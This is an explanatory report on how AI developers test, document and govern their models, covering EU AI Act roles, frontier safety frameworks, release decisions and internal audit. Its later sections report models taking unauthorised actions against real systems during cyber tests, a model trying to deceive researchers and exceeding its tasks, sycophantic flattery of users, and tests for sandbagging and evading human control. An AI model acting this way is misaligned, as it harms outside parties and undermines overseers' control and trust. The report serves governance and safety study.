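# How AI Developers Assure Their Own Models and Systems, and Document Them for Others

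## Model providers, system developers and those who depend on them

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system, or the process behind it, is trustworthy. The companies that build the technology do much of this work themselves. They test and document their models and products, and decide which risks to accept. Firms that build on someone else's model, organisations that buy the finished product, auditors and regulators then rely on those documents, and most of them cannot repeat the tests.

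The three verbs in the definition come from the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for businesses. Measuring means gathering data on how a system functions. Evaluating means judging its risks and effects, for instance against a technical standard. Communicating means sharing the findings with people inside and outside the organisation. In *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil-society groups, describes the aim as "justified trust", meaning trust based on good grounds that someone can demonstrate.

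### From accountancy and product safety to AI

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, where its meaning is stricter. APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), an Australian text, defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers enough evidence to express a conclusion, which must raise the confidence of users "other than the responsible party". *The five elements*, from ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' institute, lists the three separate parties this requires: the practitioner who checks the information, the responsible party who answers for it, and the users who read the report. An AI developer that tests its own model and publishes the results is both practitioner and responsible party, so an accountant would not call this assurance, however good the testing.

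The AI field uses the word "assurance" without requiring independence, calling the developer's own work internal assurance and an independent party's work external assurance. There are decent reasons for this looser usage. Commenters told the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, that self-assessment finds risks and limitations, builds expertise inside the company and gives independent evaluators something to verify (*Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations*, 2024). A less welcome reason is that outside checking is scarce. Partnership on AI's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust* describes current demand for external assurance as "low" and attributes this partly to unclear regulatory expectations. For many systems, most of the assurance probably comes from the developer.

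Product safety is the other source of AI assurance practices. Manufacturers in the European Union have long had to show that certain products meet legal requirements before selling them. This procedure is called conformity assessment, and the CE mark on a product signals that the manufacturer has completed it. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI by degree of risk, applies conformity assessment to high-risk AI systems. In the UK, the CDEI, a government advisory body on data ethics, drew on the same tradition when its roadmap called for something like the auditing and "kitemarking" used in other sectors.

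Buyers should be careful with the claim "We have completed a conformity assessment", because it can mean that an outsider checked the system or that its maker did. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils the requirements, but doesn't specify who does this. The UK government's worked example describes it as the job of someone independent of the product.

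Testing is narrower than assurance. It produces a measurement, such as a score on a reading-comprehension test, which becomes assurance once somebody has compared it with what the intended use requires and told the people who depend on the answer. The comparison needs a standard. In the words of the UK guide, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had by then published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

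Companies don't have to measure anything before they market a system, but the law doesn't treat their marketing as separate from their technical claims. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, the technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials and statements". A company that promises on its website that a tool works for every kind of job can therefore widen the intended purpose it is responsible for.

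### Models and systems

A model is software that has learned patterns from data during training and can apply them to new input. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can integrate into many different products. A system is the product that people operate. According to *Recital 97* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own, because they need further parts, such as a user interface. The UK guide gives the example of GPT-4, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that used it. AI agents carry out tasks by operating other software. The European Commission explains that an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model and count as a system, since it usually has an interface.

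Findings about a model do not automatically apply to a system built on it. The same model can be used in a homework helper and a medical triage service, with different instructions, filters and users. Partnership on AI advises policymakers that assurance is most critical at the system level. The UK guide also considers what it calls the broader operational context, meaning the organisation around the system, the people it affects and the split of liability between them.

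### A screening tool and four parties

Suppose a firm builds a tool for screening job applications. It has no model of its own, so it pays to use another company's general-purpose model over an API, a connection through which one program calls another. An employer uploads a job description and a batch of CVs. The tool inserts them into a prompt the firm has written, and the model returns a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate. Schnurr (2026) works through an almost identical case in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. Recruitment is on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the firm will have to meet the full set of high-risk requirements, which apply to listed systems from 2 December 2027.

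The company that trained the model is the **model provider**. The screening firm is the **system developer**. The retail chain is the **deployer**, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The applicants are the **affected persons**. EU law is confusing here because it uses "provider" for both the model provider and the system developer, and "downstream provider" for a firm that integrates a model into its system.

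The model provider knows what data went into training, which tests it ran, which safeguards it added and what it is about to change, but it may not know that a firm is using the model to rank job applicants. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that upstream suppliers may not realise their product has ended up in a high-risk system, and that the system developer may not know who all its upstream suppliers are. If the screening firm rents the model through a cloud company, its contract is with the cloud company and it may have none with the model provider. To do its part, the model provider has to learn what its customers are building and what goes wrong in those products.

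The system developer knows the prompt, the scoring rule and how the parts interact. It did not see the training data, and Schnurr notes that a developer working over an API typically cannot access the provider's logs. It needs the model provider to explain the model's intended uses, the known risks and the scope of the testing, and to warn it of any change. It also needs to know from the employer which jobs the tool will cover, who applies for them and what happens to candidates after the ranking.

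The retail chain knows its applicants and recruiters. It can find out whether anybody reads past the tenth name on the shortlist, and a year later it can see how the people it hired turned out. But it mostly cannot check the tool. Resaro's *Five Flows That Make AI Assurance Work* describes the handover from developer to deployer as a point where buyers often cannot verify what vendors tell them. Resaro sells assurance services and so gains from saying this, but it is plainly right in this example, because the chain sees neither the prompt nor the test results unless the firm shows them. The chain has to know what the tool is for, how accurate it is for people like its own applicants, and how a recruiter should check and overrule it.

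An applicant could tell if the tool had misread a qualification, but sees only the rejection. The UK guide recommends a simple and effective appeals process. This can help only if applicants know that a tool was involved and where to complain, and if their complaints reach the tool's developers. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) calls for deployers to tell developers about refinements and actual impacts so that developers can adjust their systems.

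The information needed for a bias audit can be spread across several organisations. In a scenario from the UK guide, an auditor examines a tool that sifts job candidates and finds that it favours people from a certain area, and so may favour some ethnic or age groups. The company both built and uses the tool, so the auditor can get the data and the system from one place. In the screening example, however, the firm holds the scoring rule and the retail chain holds the hiring outcomes. The model provider could miss a similar bias even after running all its general fairness tests, because the bias depends on the chain's applicants and the firm's prompt.

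Schnurr, following earlier work by Allison and colleagues, describes two ways to pass information across these gaps. The party that holds the information can push it to others, or the party that needs it can pull it by asking. The provider has to push news of a model update, since the screening firm cannot ask about a change it doesn't know about. But the provider would not think to mention how well the model processes CVs in Polish, so the firm has to ask.

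Who owes information to whom is less settled. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, on responsibilities along the value chain, the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the developer needs to comply. Schnurr recommends that this duty bind only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and that everything else pass from company to company through existing contracts. That is workable, and it spares web service providers obligations towards systems they don't know about. It would also suit large suppliers, and CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. But if the screening firm gets its model through a cloud company, it learns only what the cloud company thought to ask the model provider, and Schnurr concedes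 that Article 25 largely leaves out those upstream exchanges.

### The documents

Resaro's *A Field Guide to the AI Assurance Ecosystem* assigns to model providers and system developers the job of producing the documentation on which everyone downstream relies. The main kinds are these:

| Document | What it contains | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A model's intended uses, test results and limits, in short form | System developers |
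| System card | A longer account of a model or product together with its safeguards, usually published at release | System developers, researchers, the public |
| Frontier safety framework | A developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them | Regulators, the public |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting | Whoever decides on release |
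| Risk report | A developer's overall judgement of a model's risks, with its reasons | Company leadership, regulators |
| Technical file | The records that show a system meets legal requirements | Authorities and assessors |
| Instructions for use | How to operate a system properly, and its limits | Deployers |
| AI bill of materials | A machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system | System developers, security teams |

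In the example, the model provider publishes a model card and gives further details under contract. The screening firm keeps a technical file and gives the retail chain instructions for use. The chain reports faults back. The applicant, who has the most at stake in any single decision, is not the main reader of any of these documents.

### When the roles shift

Some companies are both model provider and system developer, as OpenAI is with its GPT models and ChatGPT. Under Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into a system and sells that system has both sets of duties. It can get information about the model more easily because the people who trained it work there, but it must still document both the model and the product. The recital exempts models used in purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect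 people's rights. An employer that trained its own model to reject job applicants would be unlikely to qualify, because the process affects applicants' rights.

Fine-tuning makes it harder to tell who counts as a model provider. Suppose the screening firm drops the API, downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can obtain) and trains it further on past applications. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, points to Commission guidance of July 2025 under which further training makes a firm a model provider only in certain cases. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, gives the test as a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Few firms will come near that. Computing power in training grows roughly with the amount of text processed. A hundred thousand applications of a thousand tokens each (tokens are word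 fragments) make 100 million tokens. If the original training used over 10 trillion, the firm has added about a thousandth of one per cent.

So the firm is still legally a system developer and has none of a model provider's duties. But even light fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, and NTIA observes that it can reduce or worsen dangers inherited from the upstream model. The model card that the firm downloaded no longer describes the model it sells, so the firm has to test again. It may also have only public documents to work from. The Act's exemption for open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models, but someone who merely downloads a model may have no contract with its provider, and on Schnurr's reading the provider then has no duty to share. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a law-journal article, puts fine-tuners in their own category between model providers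 and integrators, which seems to fit the facts better than forcing them into either.

The last case is a deployer that changes a system's purpose. In Schnurr's example, a retailer buys an applicant-screening system for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance-review data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Nobody assessed the system for any of this. Schnurr thinks the changes likely amount to a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that alters the system's purpose or affects its compliance. The retailer then takes over the system developer's legal position, including the duty to carry out a new conformity assessment. The original vendor loses that position for the modified system but still has to help. Under Article 25, as the European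 Commission reproduces it with the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies instead of only shop jobs, or lower the shortlist cut-off through a settings page that the vendor supplied. The vendor might switch to a newer model. Schnurr leaves these cases open because much depends on how broad the vendor's first assessment was. Another employer may never have bought a screening tool, but its HR staff may rank candidates themselves and ask a general-purpose assistant to summarise CVs or compare two candidates. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system, and he warns that a low threshold would make providers of a great many ordinary deployers.

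## Testing a model before release and deciding whether to release it

What the screening firm can learn about the model under its product depends on the tests the model provider ran before release. The most serious are tests for dangerous capabilities, which the largest developers run under their frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google sets out the steps in order in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, and is fairly frank about where it keeps discretion.

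### From a list of risks to a launch

Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need for that to happen. These minimums become thresholds, which Google calls Critical Capability Levels. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research. Google includes machine-learning research because a model that greatly speeds up AI development could leave society less able to manage all the other risks. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe.

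These tests can find only the risks on the list. Bias in ranking job applicants is not on it, and Google leaves such risks to its other responsibility practices. A model can therefore stay below every threshold and still rank CVs poorly. Companies also revise their lists. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, which do not include manipulation. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would address manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring use after release.

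Training produces many versions of a model, so the developer then has to choose which to test. Google carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it starts with a simpler check of features such as size, origin and general benchmark scores. It repeats the full assessment only if the model has gained meaningful capabilities that could undermine the original reasons for accepting the risk.

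Capability tests measure whether a model can carry out parts of the scenarios. For cyberattacks, a test might use the hacking puzzles that security professionals solve in competitions. Testers have to try hard to get a high score, because a low score after a half-hearted attempt is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Google therefore aims to give the model suitable scaffolding (software that lets it use tools and work through many steps) and plenty of computing time, so that the result also covers products that others will probably build on the model. But Google doesn't expect outsiders to get more out of a model for AI research than its own staff do, so for that capability it also looks at how much its own research has sped up.

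Alignment tests examine what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names three behaviours of concern: deception, unauthorised access, and reward hacking (collecting a reward in training without achieving the intended result). Alignment tests also help show whether capability scores can be trusted, since a model that deliberately underperforms in tests would look safer than it is. Google has a tracked level for models with enough situational awareness and stealth that it can't rule out the possibility that they could significantly undermine human control. It periodically assesses models that reach this level, including for use by its own staff.

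So far, the developer has assessed the risk the model would pose without safeguards, which Google calls inherent risk. The developer then adds safeguards and tests again to estimate the residual risk. Safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts, verifying users and paying outsiders who report weaknesses. Red-teamers act as attackers and try to get past these safeguards. Google's reviewers may also weigh how often people have attempted this kind of misuse before, how widely the company will release the model, and how a safeguard might fail later.

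The results go into a written residual risk assessment. If the model has reached a critical level, Google adds a safety case for deploying it. Google can't release the model externally until "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The framework doesn't name that body, but Google (2026) writes in its yearly responsibility report that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. OpenAI has had a Safety Advisory Group since its first framework in 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies.

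Developers can release a model in stages. Google allows low-risk deployments, for example to a few trusted testers, before the full assessment if the governance body accepts the risk. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have begun releasing some models to selected partners first. Monitoring continues after launch, and an incident can prompt another review of the safety case.

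### How a threshold works

Google's thresholds, and the protection it recommends for a model's weights (the trained parameters that a thief would want), are as follows:

| Threshold | A model reaches it if it | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift | helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift | helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
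| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Research acceleration | has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| Research automation | can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

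The security levels follow a scale from the research institute RAND. Google's "2+" adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. "Uplift" is the extra help a person gets compared with a world without generative AI.

For the cyber threshold, Google needs to know more than a model's score on a set of hacking tests, because "added expected harm" also depends on how many people would try an attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Experts have to estimate these. Google also sets an alert threshold below the critical one, since a model may improve before the next full assessment. In a hypothetical case where models become dangerous once they solve 60 exercises out of 100, and typically gain 15 between assessments, the alert would have to go off at 45 or lower.

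When a model sets off the alert, Google's staff examine how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. If they judge that the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may be just to move the alert. If the model has reached the critical level, its weights need security level 2+ or another level that Google assesses as adequate. Before any external release, the governance body must also be satisfied with a residual risk assessment and a safety case for the misuse safeguards. Google does not require the assessment or the safety case for internal use or further development.

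The threshold determines when Google must make a decision, but leaves it considerable freedom over what to decide. Google does not define "acceptable" numerically. It says that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and that it may wait until a model reaches the threshold to choose specific safeguards. Waiting is reasonable, because nobody can list the right defences against attacks that don't exist yet, but it means outsiders can't predict what Google will do.

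Developers may also consider what their competitors do. Google may count it in a model's favour that another company already offers similar capabilities with weaker safeguards. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model of "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". The argument for such clauses is that withholding a model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But if each company sets its standards by what the others do, standards can fall across the industry without any company deciding to lower them.

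### The same steps in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models, and three of its commitments cover the steps between listing a model's risks and deciding whether to release it.

Under Commitment 2, providers identify a model's systemic risks and develop scenarios for them. Every signatory has to consider four categories: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. To analyse the risks under Commitment 3, providers collect information that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident data, then evaluate the model, work out how harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and keep monitoring after release. Under Commitment 4, they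 define in advance which risks they will accept, using measurable tiers and a safety margin. They proceed with development or release only if the risks are acceptable, and otherwise have to act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model.

Google's procedure fits this quite closely. It uses the Code's own term, "risk acceptance determination", and its alert thresholds serve as a safety margin. The fit is weakest on "measurable", because without a figure for "severe" in a phrase like "expected harm at severe scale", two assessors could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model had reached that level.

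OpenAI responded with another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) says this document explains how the company's practices line up with the Code and with California's law on frontier AI, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new document follows the Code's order of identification, analysis and acceptance, and has risk tiers for all four of the Code's risks. These include manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier, so the Code seems to have had some effect on what OpenAI's published policies cover.

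### How much the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere had the lowest at 8%.

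| Area | Median | Best company | Best clauses combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column is the score of an imaginary company that had copied the best clause in the industry on every criterion.

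The highest score for analysis and evaluation, the part that includes thresholds, was lower than the highest score for any other part. No company expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how likely such harm would have to be before it held a model back. No company set a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards either, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get through. Some capability thresholds were more exact. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement included achieving a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that for several months.

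The companies also scored close to zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. Their median score on measures against loss of control was 6%. Only four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, scored at least 50% for a commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short, and xAI said only that it "may temporarily" shut a system down.

The marks are low, but the standard is deliberately demanding, and the team calls it aspirational. The scores are also based on documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a terse policy would do badly, and a company can score points for promises it later breaks. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI discloses in the study that it helped write the framework of G42, which finished third. The combined score of 54% is harder to dismiss, because each clause behind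 it comes from a policy that some company has already published.

Developers also have a legal reason to use vague wording. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues point out, though it isn't clear what would count as a violation. If a company said only that it "may" pause, it is hard to prove that it broke its commitment.

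At least two of the scored frameworks have since changed. Google's April 2026 version addresses some of the criticisms. Stelling and colleagues had marked the earlier version down for having a single critical level with almost no gradation, and the new one adds the lower tracked levels. It also supplies some acceptance criteria for misalignment, which the previous version explicitly lacked. Google had scored 12% for governance, and its new governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but not who conducts them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, seems right to call that section "thin" and to find that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

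Anthropic changed its policy more substantially. Its 34% score was for version 2.2. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the promise to stop training at specific danger thresholds. The company's reason, quoted in PC Gamer, was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July, centres on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review. On the SaferAI criteria, Anthropic would probably lose marks on pausing and gain some on outside scrutiny.

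OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework as well, after its own testing had gone wrong that summer.

### An update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and went along with bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained the episode in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

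OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks. The automated evaluations looked good, and people seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. A few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy, and it released the update on the basis of the good evaluation and A/B test results. In its post-mortem, it called this the wrong decision.

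The A/B test was particularly bad at detecting sycophancy, because people tend to like being flattered. Training had the same bias, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the signal that previously kept sycophancy in check. Thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks, however detailed, would not have helped either. Under a rule like Google's, which calls for a new assessment when capabilities grow, an update that changes only a model's manner might not trigger one.

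A change of this kind matters to firms that build on a model. For example, a screening tool that agrees with whatever the recruiter hints at is worse than having no tool, and the model's benchmark scores would not reveal the problem.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B test results are good. It also said it would start testing for sycophancy and give more weight to testers' impressions.

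### When the test is the hazard

To find out what a model can do, testers often turn off the safeguards that would make it refuse, and give it tools and time. In a test of cyber capabilities, a capable model without these safeguards could attack real systems and affect the people who use them if the test environment is not properly sealed.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on, and the model took unauthorised actions against a real software project. The institute reported no resulting harm. Its paper *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, when the scenario was replayed, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Testers evidently can't rely on a model to avoid unauthorised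 actions when it has internet access. Axios also describes a separate Anthropic incident that summer, in which an outside evaluator misconfigured the test environment and left it open to the internet.

During internal cyber testing in July, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to outside systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI calls this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts much of the world's open AI software. OpenAI halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and reviewed each run before letting it resume.

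Its review also found that OpenAI had been monitoring the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run and test in which models used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all such training and evaluation above a certain level of capability. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which suggests that the company took the incident seriously.

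*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came out in late July. Both companies were restricting work on models before release. Release thresholds don't help much with this kind of risk, because it arises before there is a release to decide on.

OpenAI's framework has a rule for development, which Stelling and colleagues read as a commitment to "halt further development" at the critical level. On 7 August OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level for cyberattacks. It had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold, but smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI described the evidence as preliminary and said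 Astra "may meet" the threshold, but did not declare that it had. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September. A rule that takes effect when a model reaches a threshold leaves the developer considerable freedom while it is still deciding whether the model has reached it.

### Holding models back

Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. In testing, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026).

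These are alignment faults, not capability thresholds. The persistence that makes an agent useful can also lead it to exceed its instructions, so a company that tested only for capability could have seen the result as an improvement. It is encouraging that OpenAI held back a more capable model in 2026 because of researchers' concerns. With GPT-4o in 2025, it had given good numbers more weight than testers' doubts. But one case doesn't establish a habit, and OpenAI was under unusual pressure. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day.

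In November, Anthropic delayed an earlier stage, pretraining, which is the long first phase of training on huge amounts of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that pretraining of its next model would start in January, at least six weeks later than planned, so that the company could protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the delay could run longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

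Anthropic also paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it internally for research into making future models more capable.

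Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair measure of the commercial cost, but the delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate of two to three days in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). The delay is easier to defend as time for security and alignment work than as a way to slow the field.

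Nine months earlier Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to stop training at set danger thresholds, arguing that pausing unilaterally might do more harm than good. It still went on to delay training on its own. Its conduct in November was more cautious than its written policy required. That is to the company's credit, but it is also a reason not to predict a developer's decisions from its framework. Nobody outside Anthropic can hold it to a voluntary delay, and Amodei is asking for legislation that would make some of these steps compulsory.

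## Who inside the company checks the developers' work

Executives who decide whether to release a model rely on information from their staff, much of it from the teams that built the model. Banks and airlines faced this problem long before AI companies did. They usually address it with the three lines model, which separates the people who build and sell the product from those who oversee its risks, and both groups from the internal auditors who report to the board.

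### The three lines

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) works out who would do these jobs at an AI company. The EU Code of Practice has since given much the same roles its own names.

| Role | Who does it at an AI company | What they do | Nearest term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | Research leads and product managers, up to the executive in charge of research or products | Build the models and manage the risks | Risk ownership |
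| Second line | Risk management, legal and compliance staff | Advise the developers, monitor them and challenge them | Risk support and monitoring |
| Third line | Internal auditors | Check the work of developers and risk staff, and report to the board | Risk assurance |
| Governing body | The board of directors | Oversees the executives | Risk oversight |

Suppose a research team tests a model for hacking skills and gets a low score. A risk manager might ask why the model had only one attempt at each exercise. An internal auditor would look at how the company chooses its tests and whether anyone acted on the risk manager's objection. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) notes that auditors are often described as the board's "eyes and ears". The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on how large the risks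 are.

Boards need this help because their non-executive directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they are supposed to oversee. Schuett gives the example of OpenAI in 2023, when the directors who dismissed chief executive Sam Altman reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett warns that many details are not public and that it's hard to tell whether internal auditors would have changed anything.

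Safety researchers are harder to assign to a line of defense. Someone who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then measures how often it refuses is testing their own work, whatever their job title. Schuett observes that safety and ethics teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management and advises companies against making them the second line.

Most large companies outside AI appear to use the three lines model. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. AI companies were slower to adopt it. In 2022 Schuett found that the big technology companies had internal auditors but did not seem to have adopted the model, and that the auditors often neglected AI's risks to society. In a 2024 revision of a later paper, he wrote, based on public information, that no frontier developer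 seemed to have an internal audit function covering its risk management.

By 2026, AI companies appear to have only partly adopted internal checks on their developers' work. OpenAI has at least three bodies with some oversight role: a Safety and Security Committee, a Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). Google has launch reviews. Committees like OpenAI's can question developers and advise executives, but neither they nor Google's reviews show that staff independent of management regularly check whether the whole process works.

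Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice goes further. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that model providers who sign the Code must allocate all four responsibilities, describe the allocation in their safety frameworks, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Auditors need computing power to rerun tests rather than only read about them. The Commission considers the allocation of responsibilities the part most in need of clarification, so its report concentrates on that and supplies a detailed checklist.

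There is little evidence that the model reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it does, only research on internal audit alone. In one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The sample was small, and the survey did not measure whether risk actually fell. Critics add that risk staff often lack the skills to challenge developers, and that several layers of checking can lead everyone to assume somebody else has found the problem. Schuett still thinks the model is worth adopting, mainly because some faults will go unnoticed unless it is someone's job to look for them.

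### An audit procedure from 2020

"Internal audit" can also mean any audit by a company's own staff, whether or not they report to the board. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed an early and detailed procedure for such audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). Outside researchers had already exposed serious faults in AI products, such as facial analysis software that made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, but they usually found them after the product had gone on sale. Raji and colleagues wanted companies to find such faults before launch and to leave a "transparency trail" of documents at every stage.

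| Stage | Main documents |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment; the product team's requirements and statement of principles |
| Mapping | Map of the people involved; overview of the system; findings from interviews with engineers |
| Artifact collection | Checklist of required documents; model cards; datasheets describing the training data |
| Testing | Results of attempts to make the system fail; chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
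| Reflection | Updated failure analysis; plan for fixing faults; design history file; summary report |

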